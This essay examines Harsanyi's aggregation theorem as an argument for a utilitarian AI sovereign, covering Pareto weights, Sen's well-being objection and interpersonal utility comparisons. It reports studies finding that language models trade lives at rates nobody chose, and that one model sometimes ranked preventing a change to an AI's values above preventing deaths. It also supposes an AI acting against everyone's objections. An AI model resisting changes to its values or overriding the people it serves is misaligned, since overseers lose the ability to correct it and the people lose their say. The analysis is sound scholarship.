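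One reader asked Demski how we could learn anything about conflicts between people from Pareto improvements, which involve none. The theorem applies to conflicts because it requires the AI to trade Ann's utility against Bob's at a constant rate, though it doesn't determine what that rate is. If a gain of 0.2 for Ann exactly makes up for a loss of 0.1 for Bob, then a gain of 0.4 must make up for a loss of 0.2, however well or badly off the two of them are. The AI may not count Bob's losses more heavily when he is worse off, except to the extent that his own utility function already does.

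Holden Karnofsky, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, describes a consequence of this in *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, an essay about doing good in general. He considers "utility legions", his term for large groups whose members could each gain a modest benefit, such as a $5 bednet. On Harsanyi's premises, if the recipients are alike, a million bednets are worth exactly a million times as much as one, so a large enough group outweighs everything else. Many people would value the million bednets at much less than that. An AI sovereign would constantly deal with such groups, like the million city residents who want the dam.

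*The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies the theorem to existing AI systems, using it to justify training language models on the sum of their users' utilities. It adds the premise that society treats users symmetrically, so each user's utility gets equal weight. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that its utilities are for definite outcomes, while the theorem's are for lotteries. The difference matters because the theorem sums utilities that reproduce people's choices among lotteries, and utilities that only predict which of two answers a user will prefer may not reproduce those choices.

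Critics of utilitarianism in AI development often target something other than the argument from Harsanyi's theorem. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that utilitarians at AI companies might accept human extinction in return for a universe full of happy machines. It attacks the view that we should maximise pleasure minus suffering across all sentient beings, including AIs. Harsanyi's theorem alone doesn't imply this view. Its sum covers only the people included at the start, and its utilities represent their preferences, which may be for things other than pleasure.

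### The argument step by step

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise a common view on which an AI that serves many people should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. Harsanyi's theorem can supply an argument for this view, and with further premises for a utilitarian sovereign:

1. The AI acts for a fixed list of people.
2. Each of them ranks prospects in line with the expected utility axioms, and they all agree on the probabilities.
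3. The AI's own ranking should obey the same axioms.
4. The AI's ranking should follow the Pareto principle.
5. So, by Harsanyi's theorem, the AI should rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's vNM utilities.
6. A person's vNM utility measures that person's well-being.
7. People's utilities can be put on a common scale, and on that scale everyone should have the same weight.
8. So the AI should rank prospects by total well-being.
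9. An AI with the right ranking may act on it, even when some people object.
10. So an AI sovereign should govern as a utilitarian.

Mennen and Demski both argue for step 5, leave the weights open, and don't rely on step 6. Mennen warns that twice as much vNM utility doesn't mean twice as much of what we ordinarily call good, which makes step 6 harder to defend. Demski's conclusion is a form of preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters is how far people's preferences are satisfied. A preference utilitarian doesn't need step 6 but still needs a common scale.

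### A second result under Harsanyi's name

The claim in Russell's slides differs slightly from Harsanyi's theorem. It concerns a single policy, meaning a complete plan for what the AI will do in every situation. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is better for one person without being worse for another. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) prove that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of people's expected utilities, as long as the AI can also choose between policies at random. They use this lemma to prove a theorem about people with different beliefs, and in the abstract they credit the version for people with the same beliefs to Harsanyi.

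The lemma is easiest to see in a picture. Suppose an AI that serves Ann and Bob has three policies:

| Policy | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's plan | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Bob's plan | 0 | 1 |

We can plot the policies on a graph, with Ann's utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. The AI can reach any point on the straight line between two policies by choosing between them at random, so the available points form a solid shape with no dents. The Pareto-optimal policies lie along its upper right edge. We can lay a ruler against any point on this edge so that the whole shape lies on one side of the ruler. With more people, the graph has more dimensions, and the ruler becomes a flat surface called a supporting hyperplane.

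The slope of the ruler gives the weights. All points along the ruler have the same weighted sum, and no available point has a higher one. The compromise is a corner, so the ruler can rest there at many angles, and many weights fit. The compromise has the highest weighted sum whenever Ann's weight is between half of Bob's and three times Bob's. If her weight is above that range, her own plan has the highest sum, and if it is below, Bob's does.

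Critch and Russell also state the converse, that anything that maximises a weighted sum with no negative weights is Pareto-optimal. This can fail when a weight is zero. An AI that gives Bob no weight may throw away something he wants even though keeping it would leave Ann no worse off.

The lemma is little help in deciding how the AI should choose, because we can work out the weights after it has chosen on other grounds. For example, if it picks Ann's plan because she paid for the machine, weights of 4 for Ann and 1 for Bob fit that choice. If it picks Bob's plan because he won a coin toss, weights of 1 for Ann and 3 for Bob fit. Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* describes how to calculate from an outcome alone how much each person counted.

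The LessWrong post *A fungibility theorem* also presents the lemma as a reason for people with conflicting values to give those values fixed weights. It distinguishes the lemma from Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that society already has a utility function. In the comments, Wei Dai asked what the weights were for. A designer could use a bargaining rule to find a fair policy, calculate the weights that fit it, and program them into an AI, but the AI would then work out the same policy again, so the designer could just tell it to carry out that policy.

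Wei Dai's other objection was that the weights may change with the options. For example, an egalitarian AI might try to make the lower of the two expected utilities as high as possible. From the table it would choose a lottery with a 5/6 chance of the compromise and a 1/6 chance of Bob's plan, which gives both people about 0.67. This choice is Pareto-optimal, but it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities only if Bob's weight is twice Ann's. If Ann's and Bob's utilities were swapped, the AI would again choose a lottery that gives both about 0.67, but Ann's weight would then have to be twice Bob's. Each choice maximises some weighted sum, but no single set of weights fits both.

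Harsanyi's theorem gives one set of weights for every choice in the ranking, which rules out the egalitarian AI, but only if the ranking must obey the expected utility axioms. The egalitarian AI breaks one of these, the independence axiom. It gives Ann's plan and Bob's plan each a score of zero, the lowest possible, but gives a coin toss between them 0.5.

*A fungibility theorem* replies to Wei Dai that the AI could commit at the outset to a policy for all its future choices. Suppose the two situations above are equally likely. The egalitarian AI, which deals with each situation as it comes, gives each person an expected utility of 0.67. If it had committed to the compromise in both situations, each person's expected utility would have been 0.7. So its way of choosing isn't Pareto-optimal when judged in advance.

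This reply is strong, but it doesn't show that the weights should come first. The AI could apply its egalitarian rule to the policy as a whole. It would then choose the compromise in both situations, and equal weights would fit. If the first situation had a probability of 90%, the same rule would lead to a policy that fits weights of 1 and 2. The weights still follow from the choice, and they depend on how likely the AI thinks each situation is. Critch and Russell show that when people disagree about those probabilities, the weights have to shift as one person's predictions turn out better than another's.

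Conflating the two results makes a strong conclusion seem to follow from a weak premise. Few people would object to an AI that never passes up a chance to benefit someone without making anyone else worse off. But concluding that the AI must use fixed weights for all its choices also requires either Harsanyi's demand that its ranking obey the axioms or a commitment made in advance on agreed probabilities.

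### Which premise to reject

Mennen urged readers to trust the axioms over their intuitions about equality. One early commenter replied that nobody has to accept a theorem's conclusion, but those who reject it can be asked which premise they reject. Another suggested showing the theorem to people who want to design such an AI, to see how they react. Some would readily accept that the system has to work this way, and others would look for a flaw in the theorem. The commenter wanted the team to include at least some people who would look for a flaw.

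A different reply was that Mennen had shown only that an AI with another rule could make a choice everyone rejects, not how likely or how bad that would be. Mennen answered that nobody could rely on the AI never meeting such a case. Designers would be tempted to add an exception so that the AI always takes an option that is best for everyone, but then its choices would no longer fit the expected utility axioms.

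With the exception in place, the AI that adds square roots of utilities ranks the coin flip above 0.4 each, because both people do. But it still ranks 0.4 each above giving one person 1 and the other 0, and it ranks that unequal outcome equal to the coin flip. These rankings violate transitivity, so the AI has no consistent ranking of the three options.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if an AI obeys the expected utility axioms and violates the Pareto principle only slightly, its rule must be close to a weighted sum. In the coin-flip example, the square-root rule can leave each person almost 0.25 worse off, while a power of 0.9, which is closer to a sum, can leave them only about 0.04 worse off. The result concerns the size of the violations, and how often they would occur depends on which choices the AI faces. A designer who cares a great deal about equality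 could therefore reasonably accept a mild departure from the sum.

Each of the main objections to the argument targets a particular premise:

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| The AI acts for a fixed list of people | Its decisions affect who will exist and what they will want, and the list may leave out animals or digital minds |
| People obey the axioms and agree on probabilities | Real people's choices are often inconsistent, and they disagree about the facts |
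| The AI's ranking should obey the axioms | If six people want one slice of pie, rolling a die seems fairer than just handing it to someone, but the axioms don't allow the AI to prefer the die if it finds all six outcomes equally good |
| The AI should follow the Pareto principle | People may agree on a gamble only because they hold different false beliefs, or the gamble may be sure to leave someone badly off |
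| vNM utility measures well-being | The numbers may reflect how someone feels about risk instead of how well their life goes |
| A common scale exists, with equal weights | Choices among gambles don't reveal whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss |
| The right ranking entitles the AI to act | People may have a claim to decide for themselves, even if they decide worse |

Karnofsky would keep the axioms of expected utility theory, which critics often question first because they look the most demanding. When he doubts utilitarianism, he suspects two premises that sound harmless: that there is a definite set of people who matter, and that we should always prefer what is better for someone and worse for no one.

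## Is the weighted sum a sum of well-being?

Utilitarians care about the sum of well-being, while Harsanyi's theorem concerns a sum of vNM utilities. In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had given no reason to think these are the same. Sen did not dispute the mathematics, but argued that vNM utility describes how people choose between risky prospects, which may not match how well their lives go. His objection applies to the online post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, which presents the theorem as showing that anyone who accepts a few reasonable assumptions must be a total utilitarian.

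Mongin and Pivato use money to illustrate the problem. Suppose Clara prefers $500 for certain to a coin toss between $1,000 and $0. If $0 has utility 0 and $1,000 has utility 1, then $500 must have a utility above 0.5, say 0.7. The first $500 therefore adds 0.7 to her utility and the next $500 adds only 0.3. These utilities represent only her preferences between options, so they don't show that the first $500 does her more than twice as much good. Perhaps both sums would do her equal good, and she simply dislikes taking chances.

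Weymark, whose 1991 survey made the objection widely known, added that we need not use vNM numbers at all. As Fleurbaey and Mongin explain in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2015), we could square the utility of every lottery (if none is negative) and still describe the same preferences. Society's ranking would also stay the same, but its formula would no longer be a weighted sum of the new numbers.

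Harsanyi rejected Sen's objection. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, quotes his reply that Sen was proposing an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Harsanyi saw no point in refusing to call vNM utilities welfare if society always maximises a weighted sum of them and uses them to represent people's interests. Sen had already set out the disagreement in 1976 as an imaginary conversation. One character asks what welfare numbers could stand for if nobody can infer them from behaviour. The other replies that they reflect his own views, reached by introspection, about how well off people are.

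### How caution turns into concern for the worse off

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk work through a case in which the difference matters. Assume that well-being comes in amounts that we can compare between people, which is a separate question. Suppose too that everyone's vNM utility is the square root of their well-being. An AI sovereign gives two people equal weight and adds their utilities:

| Well-being of the two people | Total well-being | Sum of utilities |
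|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 4.47 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 3.16 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 3.46 |

A utilitarian would be indifferent between the top two rows, but the AI prefers 5 each. It even prefers 3 each to 10 and 0, although total well-being is then four units lower. Its ranking is prioritarian, meaning that a gain in well-being counts for more the worse off its recipient is. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this view in the 1990s.

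All of Harsanyi's premises hold here. The square root describes how the people themselves feel about risk. Each would rather have 3 for certain, with a utility of 1.73, than a coin toss between 10 and 0, with an expected utility of 1.58. So when the AI prefers giving both people 3 to tossing a coin for who gets 10, it does what both of them want. An AI whose designers took square roots of people's *utilities* would instead override preferences that everyone shares.

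Other relationships between utility and well-being lead to other rankings:

| Utility | Coin toss between 10 and 0, for one person | 5 each, compared with 10 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being, or any straight-line function of it | As good as 5 for certain | Equally good |
| Square root of well-being | Worse than 5 for certain | Better |
| Square of well-being | Better than 5 for certain | Worse |

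Harsanyi's premises therefore tie the right attitude to risk in one life to the right attitude to inequality between lives. A prioritarian who accepts them must also think that people should be cautious when their choices affect only themselves. Anyone who thinks that people should happily accept fair gambles with their own well-being, but that society should favour the worse off, must reject a premise.

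Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that Sen was right that the theorem supports utilitarianism only if utility is a straight-line function of well-being. Mongin and Pivato add that this leaves open whether vNM utility measures well-being. Sen's argument shows only that it might not, but some critics have treated the argument as proof that it does not.

Part of Harsanyi's conclusion holds even if utility is not a linear function of well-being. As long as each person's utility depends only on their own well-being and rises with it, the AI's score has a separate term for each person, so how the AI trades Ann's well-being against Bob's cannot depend on how Clara is doing. This excludes views on which gaps in well-being between people matter in themselves, as well as rules that rank outcomes only by the well-being of the worst-off person.

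### Roemer's gamblers

John Roemer, in a chapter of the book that Fleurbaey and colleagues edited, gives an example in which adding vNM utilities leads to less equality than a utilitarian would want. Alicia and Bogdan care only about their own welfare. Each gets welfare of √*x* from *x* pounds, and facing a gamble cheers them up. While Alicia waits for a coin toss between £100 and nothing, her welfare is √50, or 7.07, the same as she would get from £50 for certain. She therefore ranks gambles by their average payout, so we can use the cash itself as her vNM utility.

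Roemer has Harsanyi's impartial observer divide money between the two, and an AI that followed the aggregation theorem would also use a weighted sum of their cash. With equal weights, every division of £100 would score the same. If Alicia's weight were slightly larger, the AI would give her everything. A utilitarian who measured welfare directly would give them £50 each, for a total welfare of 14.1 instead of the 10 produced by giving Alicia everything. Roemer argues that choosing the weights after seeing the options, so that the two methods agree, would leave the formula with no content, because weights chosen this way could fit any efficient division.

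A weakness of the example is that, in Greaves's statement of the theorem, an outcome must include everything that matters to anyone's well-being. Alicia's excitement matters to her well-being, so £100 after a suspenseful coin toss and £100 as a gift are different outcomes, and her utility no longer depends on cash alone. The square-root case illustrates Sen's point without this complication, because it assumes only that people would rather not gamble with how well their lives go.

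### Should people be neutral about risks to their well-being?

One way to complete Harsanyi's argument is to claim that such caution is a mistake. Broome calls this claim Bernoulli's hypothesis, crediting the idea to Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 paper on risk. It holds that one prospect is at least as good for someone as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as high. Well-being would then itself be a vNM utility function. Two such functions for the same person can differ only in their zero and unit, so utility would have to be a straight-line function of well-being.

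Broome concedes that the hypothesis looks implausible at first. It implies that 5 units of well-being for certain are worse than a gamble with a 51% chance of 10 and a 49% chance of 0. Some of our resistance may come from thinking about money, where the second £50,000 usually does less good than the first. The hypothesis already allows for that, because it is about well-being rather than money. Even so, someone with a decent life who refuses to stake it on those odds makes no obvious mistake.

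Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument. Suppose it makes no moral difference who has which level of well-being, so that 10 for Grace and 0 for Hugo is exactly as good as the reverse. If the AI adds their utilities, then

*u*(Grace at 10) + *u*(Hugo at 0) = *u*(Grace at 0) + *u*(Hugo at 10).

Going from 0 to 10 must therefore add as much to Grace's utility as to Hugo's. The same is true of every other pair of levels, so their utilities follow the same curve and they have the same attitude to risk.

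If their attitudes differ, the AI can't be impartial between them. Let Grace be cautious, with a utility of √(*w*/10) at well-being *w*, and let Hugo be bold, with a utility of (*w*/10)². The AI has one course of treatment to give:

| Effect of treatment on well-being | Grace's gain in utility | Hugo's gain in utility |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 5 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| From 5 to 10 | 0.29 | 0.75 |

With equal weights, the AI rescues Grace when both are badly off but treats Hugo when both are doing fairly well, though each would gain 5 units in either case. Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because the AI would have to give Hugo 2.8 times Grace's weight to be neutral about the rescue, but give Grace 2.6 times Hugo's to be neutral about the treatment.

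Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find it incredible that everyone must have the same attitude to risk. But if everyone must, they think neutrality has a special claim to be that attitude, because it is symmetrical between caution and boldness. This argument seems to me too quick to support the hypothesis, because a prioritarian can agree that a single attitude is right for everyone and say that it is caution.

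 Real people also differ in how they feel about risk, which might be a reason to doubt the premises that force them together.

*Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer* (2010) takes that approach to Harsanyi's observer argument. The observer is uncertain both about who they will be and about what will happen to that person. If the observer need not treat these two risks alike, the axioms lead to a sum of *transformed* utilities, *f*₁(*U*₁) + … + *f*ₙ(*U*ₙ). Each person can have a different transformation, so the rule can allow for Grace's caution and Hugo's boldness, but it is no longer Harsanyi's simple sum.

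### Letting risk define the quantities

Broome's own answer to Sen is that we have no clear idea of *how much* better one life is than another until we bring in risk. Suppose a coin toss between a banana and a coconut is exactly as good for someone as an apple. Broome compares this to a pair of scales on which a banana and a coconut balance two apples. This equivalence gives us a reason to say that the apple is halfway between the other two in how good it is for that person. If we define amounts of well-being this way, Bernoulli's hypothesis is true by construction.

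Broome stresses that the definition has moral consequences, because a utilitarian will act on the resulting totals. Someone with a clear rival idea of quantity could object to the definition, but Broome doubts that anybody has one. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepted that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he argued that Broome and Risse's proposal still falls short.

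Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe six rival ways to measure well-being. Give a good life the value 1 and a neutral one the value 0. Each method then has its own test for whether some other life is worth one half:

| Method | The life is worth one half if… | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles (vNM) | it is as good as a coin toss between the good life and the neutral one | Neutrality about risks to well-being |
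| Trade-offs between people | two people living it are worth one person living the good life | Moral value is the sum of well-being |
| Trade-offs over time | two years of it are as good as one year of the good life | Well-being adds up over time |
| Trade-offs between goods | half as much pleasure, with no achievement, would match it | Different goods contribute independently |
| Just-noticeable differences | it is half as many barely noticeable steps of pleasure above neutral | Only pleasure matters, and all steps are equal |
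| Physiology | the relevant hormone level or rate of neuron firing is half as high | Only pleasure matters, and it tracks one physical quantity |
| Ranking changes | moving from neutral to this life is as good as moving from it to the good life | People can compare changes directly |

Most of the rival ways to measure well-being rest on assumptions at least as doubtful as neutrality about risk. Measuring it by trade-offs between people can't help defend utilitarianism, because that method already assumes that well-being should be summed. Ranking changes in well-being is the most serious rival because it assumes so little about well-being. A person could judge that going from 0 to 5 matters exactly as much as going from 5 to 10, and still prefer a certain 5 to a coin toss between 10 and 0. If such judgements have a definite meaning, Sen's objection stands, and the weighted sum need not be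 a sum of well-being.

Greaves calls Harsanyi's dispute with Sen and Weymark a "semantic storm in a teacup". She compares it to a team moving cubic boxes, one of whom asks whether a box "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" refers to the length of a side, but if it refers to volume, a doorway about 1.26 times as wide is enough. Everyone knows which box is bigger, but ordinary usage never settled what "twice as big" means. In her view, "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before the 1940s, and Harsanyi helped utilitarians by choosing one precise meaning and showing that, on his premises, a weighted form of their theory is then true.

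She also favours the vNM scale because it comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking. It therefore reflects how much a change matters to someone's life, which a count of distinguishable brain states might not do. She regards her case as tentative because it depends on unsettled questions about how words get their meanings.

If Greaves is right, the square-root example is incomplete until somebody explains what makes a well-being of 10 twice a well-being of 5. But her reply is a better defence of the word "utilitarian" than of the case for utilitarianism. If what counts as twice the well-being was open, someone else could choose a scale on which the same AI is prioritarian, and the AI would make the same choices either way. An argument for maximising total pleasure, measured by its felt intensity, would not automatically support maximising Harsanyi's sum.

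### Starting from a classical utilitarian

Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer Sen without redefining well-being. They introduce an observer who is already a utilitarian in the old sense and ranks certain outcomes by adding up well-being, which the observer measures without reference to risk. Their main assumptions, apart from some technical ones about continuity and the diversity of people's situations, are these:

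1. Each person's preferences over lotteries obey the expected utility axioms.
2. Among certain outcomes, each person prefers those that give them more well-being.
3. The utilitarian observer's ranking can be extended to lotteries so that it obeys the axioms too, and so that the observer is indifferent whenever everyone else is.

Each person's well-being is therefore one of their vNM utility functions. Any other observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions, including strong Pareto, must then rank riskless outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being, with positive but possibly unequal weights.

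The proof starts from the assumption that the utilitarian observer ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being. By Harsanyi's theorem, the same observer ranks them by a weighted sum of vNM utilities. Moving a unit of well-being from Ann to Bob leaves the total unchanged, so it must leave the weighted sum unchanged too. Ann's weighted utility must therefore fall by as much as Bob's rises, whatever levels of well-being they start from. This is possible only if everyone's utility rises linearly with their well-being.

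The third assumption matters most, as the square-root case shows. Two people with those preferences are each indifferent between 2.5 units for certain and a coin toss between 10 and 0. So both are indifferent between getting 2.5 each and a coin toss that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. The utilitarian observer would have to be indifferent too. But the total is 10 however the toss lands and only 5 if each gets 2.5, so the expected utility axioms require the observer to prefer the toss. So for these people there is no extension of the kind that Fleurbaey and Mongin assume.

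Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that Harsanyi could not consistently reject the assumption, and that they know of no utilitarian who would. That is a fair answer to the charge that his theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, but it gives a prioritarian no reason to become a utilitarian. They say they aim to answer Sen rather than to establish utilitarianism. A prioritarian can accept Harsanyi's conditions, hold that people are right to be cautious about their well-being, and conclude that the classical utilitarian has no acceptable way of dealing with risk.

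Greaves instead objects that if well-being has no definite quantities apart from risk, then the classical utilitarian's sum is "uninterpreted mathematics" and the theorem has no independent benchmark to start from. Her defence of Harsanyi therefore can't be combined with theirs, which requires a measure of well-being that she denies we have.

### What the AI would be adding up

If an AI sovereign infers people's vNM utilities from their choices under risk and maximises the sum on some common scale, it is utilitarian about the preferences those choices reveal. This is enough for a preference utilitarian like Demski. Whether the AI is also utilitarian about welfare depends on a further premise, such as Bernoulli's hypothesis or Broome's definition. More data about gambles cannot establish that premise, because the same choices could come from people who are neutral about risks to their well-being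 and whose well-being equals their utility, or from cautious people whose well-being is the square of their utility.

The designers could instead measure well-being directly, perhaps by asking people to rank changes in their lives, and have the AI maximise the expected total. If people are averse to risks to their well-being on that measure, the AI will sometimes overrule all of them. Suppose a million people each have a well-being of 5, and a policy has a 51% chance of raising everyone to 10 and a 49% chance of reducing everyone to 0. The policy raises expected total well-being by 100,000, so the AI adopts it. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, they would all object, because they would want at least a 71% chance of success. The AI therefore violates the Pareto principle, and the designers could not defend it by citing Harsanyi's theorem.

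## Can one person's utility be compared with another's?

Ann and Bob now live next door to each other, with a thin wall between them. Bob wants to play the drums in the evening, and Ann wants to read. An AI that governs them both knows their vNM utilities and chooses by the sum:

| | Ann | Bob | Sum | Bob, times ten | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drums allowed | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 7 | 7.2 |
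| Quiet evenings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 5 | 5.8 |

With the original numbers, the AI chooses quiet evenings. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten changes none of his preferences, but the AI now allows the drums. Offering Bob more gambles won't help the AI decide which scale to use, because both scales predict all his choices equally well.

*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) distinguishes comparisons of levels from comparisons of units. A level comparison concerns who is better off. For example, Greaves and Lederman are each better off today than the average slave was in ancient Rome. A unit comparison concerns the size of a change. For example, a donor who gives $5 to buy a child a mosquito net loses far less than the child can expect to gain. Ranking options by total utility for a fixed population requires only unit comparisons, because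 adding a constant to one person's utilities raises every option's total by the same amount.

Greaves and Lederman think it implausible to deny that there are any facts about how one person's well-being compares with another's. But such facts are hard to explain if a good life consists in getting what one prefers. Emily has one ranking of possible worlds and Faruk has another, and nothing obvious connects the two. Someone who thinks that well-being is pleasure can at least look for similar brain states in the two people.

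Engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources already make unit comparisons. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a power grid that cannot take all the electricity its customers' solar panels produce. The operator could minimise the total energy wasted, or maximise the sum of the logarithms of each customer's deliveries. The first rule treats the loss of a kilowatt as equally bad for every customer, while the second treats a 1% cut in deliveries that way.

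### The sceptics

The economist Lionel Robbins doubted that there was a scientific basis for comparing one person's utility with another's. In a 1938 article he retold a story about an official in India who tried to explain utilitarianism to a Brahmin. The Brahmin rejected it, saying he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathize with the Brahmin, but could think of no observation that would prove him wrong. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction was a moral assumption rather than a scientific finding.

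Arrow shared this doubt, which is why his impossibility theorem uses only rankings. In a later interview, quoted in Caradonna and Raines's *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), he said that he would like to be a utilitarian and had no objection to adding utilities if there was something to add. But he asked, "What are those objects we are adding up?"

### Does the theorem need comparisons?

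Harsanyi's theorem ends with a weighted sum of people's utilities, so it seems that comparisons between people must enter somewhere. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace a long dispute about where. Broome argued in 1987 that the theorem assumes that comparisons are possible. Richard Jeffrey had argued in 1971 that they follow from it. If we know everyone's own preferences and have a social ranking we judge fair, we can work out the comparisons from the weights. For example, if a fair ranking is indifferent between raising Ann's utility by 0.2 and raising Bob's by 0.1, the two gains must be equally large. However, we may need to compare Ann's gain with Bob's before we can tell whether the ranking is fair.

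The philosopher Jake Nebel rejects both views. In *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022), he argues that the theorem neither presupposes comparisons nor produces them, and that treating the weights as "dimensional constants" shows this. A courier might charge £2 per kilogram and £3 per metre, so a parcel that weighs 4 kg and is 1 m long costs £11. The two rates convert kilograms and metres into money, which can be added. The courier doesn't have to add kilograms to metres or find that a metre equals one and a half kilograms. Similarly, Ann's weight converts her utility into moral value, and Bob's weight does the same for his. This is why Bob's weight depends on the units of his utility, just as a price per gram is a thousandth of a price per kilogram.

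Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Nebel, and their fruit proof supports him, since it doesn't compare Ann's enjoyment with Bob's. The formula therefore makes sense even to someone who doubts such comparisons are possible. But an AI still needs the rates, which the theorem doesn't supply.

### Acting as if

Harsanyi thought that a consistent chooser could not avoid having such rates, and in 1955 he defended this by analogy with probability. A rational person has to act as if they assigned a numerical probability to every hypothesis, even when they know too little to do so objectively. In the same way, he argued, someone whose social choices are rational and impartial has to act as if they made numerical comparisons between people's utilities. If an AI obeys his premises, its choice between drums and quiet reveals something about the rate at which it trades Bob's utility against Ann's. An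 observer who saw enough of its choices could work out the rate exactly.

Any AI that meets Harsanyi's conditions compares people's utilities, even if its designers refuse to discuss the matter, so such comparisons are not peculiar to a utilitarian AI. But the analogy with probability is weak in one respect. Someone who puts the chance of rain in the desert at 90% will see many dry days and can correct the figure, whereas an AI can consistently count Bob's gains a thousand times as heavily as Ann's without any later event contradicting it.

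Some economists accept this and treat comparisons as only what the social observer's choices reveal. Karni and Weymark, in a paper on relative utilitarianism, mention this view as a response to Sen and attribute one version to the economist Ken Binmore. The view gives the weights a definite meaning, but designers cannot use it to judge whether an AI's weights are acceptable, because any consistent set would pass.

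### Trade-off rates in language models

Researchers have begun to estimate rates of this kind in existing AI systems. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average utility and some random variation. The more reliably a language model picks one outcome over another, the further apart their average utilities are.

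"Utility Engineering" estimated exchange rates using outcomes of the form "*N* units of *X*", such as a number of lives saved in a particular country, and fitted a logarithmic utility curve for each *X*. Suppose the curve is ln *N* + 0.7 for one country and ln *N* for another. One life in the first country then counts for about as much as two in the second, because ln 2 is about 0.7. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

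These rates are not Harsanyi's weights. His formula gives each additional person saved the same value, if the people are alike, whereas on a logarithmic curve each additional person adds less value than the one before. The rates also describe a model's own preferences between outcomes, which nobody derived from the preferences of the people affected. They still show that a system can trade lives at rates its developers never chose.

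Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences survived translation, rewording and changes in layout. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they also survive a change of task. Five models chose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money and the shutdown of an AI. They did this with no other task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, for a total of 122,500 choices per model.

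The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates changed much more. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided the highest rate in any setting by the lowest. The median ratio, averaged over the five models, was 2.47, and ranged from 1.69 for the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The monetary value a model put on a human life typically varied by a factor of 1.89. For six of the seven regions, Claude ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them when it had no task.

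Comparing the highest of five rates with the lowest makes the instability look larger than the typical shift between two settings, which was a factor of 1.55. The rates also depend on treating "no change" as zero, so they can vary widely when an outcome's utility is close to zero. And as Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge, a model may be adjusting to the user's apparent expectations, with no change in its underlying preferences. Even a factor of 1.55 is a problem for the as-if argument, because Harsanyi's chooser has one set of weights for every decision.

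It is also unclear how far these stated preferences guide what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to models' choices between outcomes such as saving 1,000 people from a named country or 60 giant pandas. It then made such outcomes depend on success at a separate writing task, to test whether the models would perform better for outcomes they preferred. It reports a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behaviour. A designer wanting to know an AI sovereign's real trade-off rates would therefore have to look at its decisions as well as its answers.

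### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's other answer relies on his impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being anyone in society. The observer has to compare being Ann in her circumstances with being Bob in his, and Harsanyi hoped this would provide a way to compare their utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the argument using the same fruit as before. Their main premise, the principle of acceptance, is that when the observer imagines being Ann, with her tastes and other traits, they must rank prospects as she does. Ann's utility scale therefore fits onto part of the observer's scale with its proportions unchanged. But the observer still has to decide where that part begins and ends. Here are two observers who both accept that Ann and Bob like bananas best and coconuts least:

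| | First observer's utility | Second observer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Being Ann with a coconut | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Being Ann with a banana | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Being Bob with a coconut | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Being Bob with a banana | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Equal chance of being either, if Ann gets the only banana | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Equal chance of being either, if Bob gets the only banana | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The first observer would give the banana to Ann, and the second would give it to Bob. Both are impartial and maximise a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities. They disagree because getting a banana instead of a coconut in Ann's place adds 0.6 to the first observer's utility but only 0.2 to the second's.

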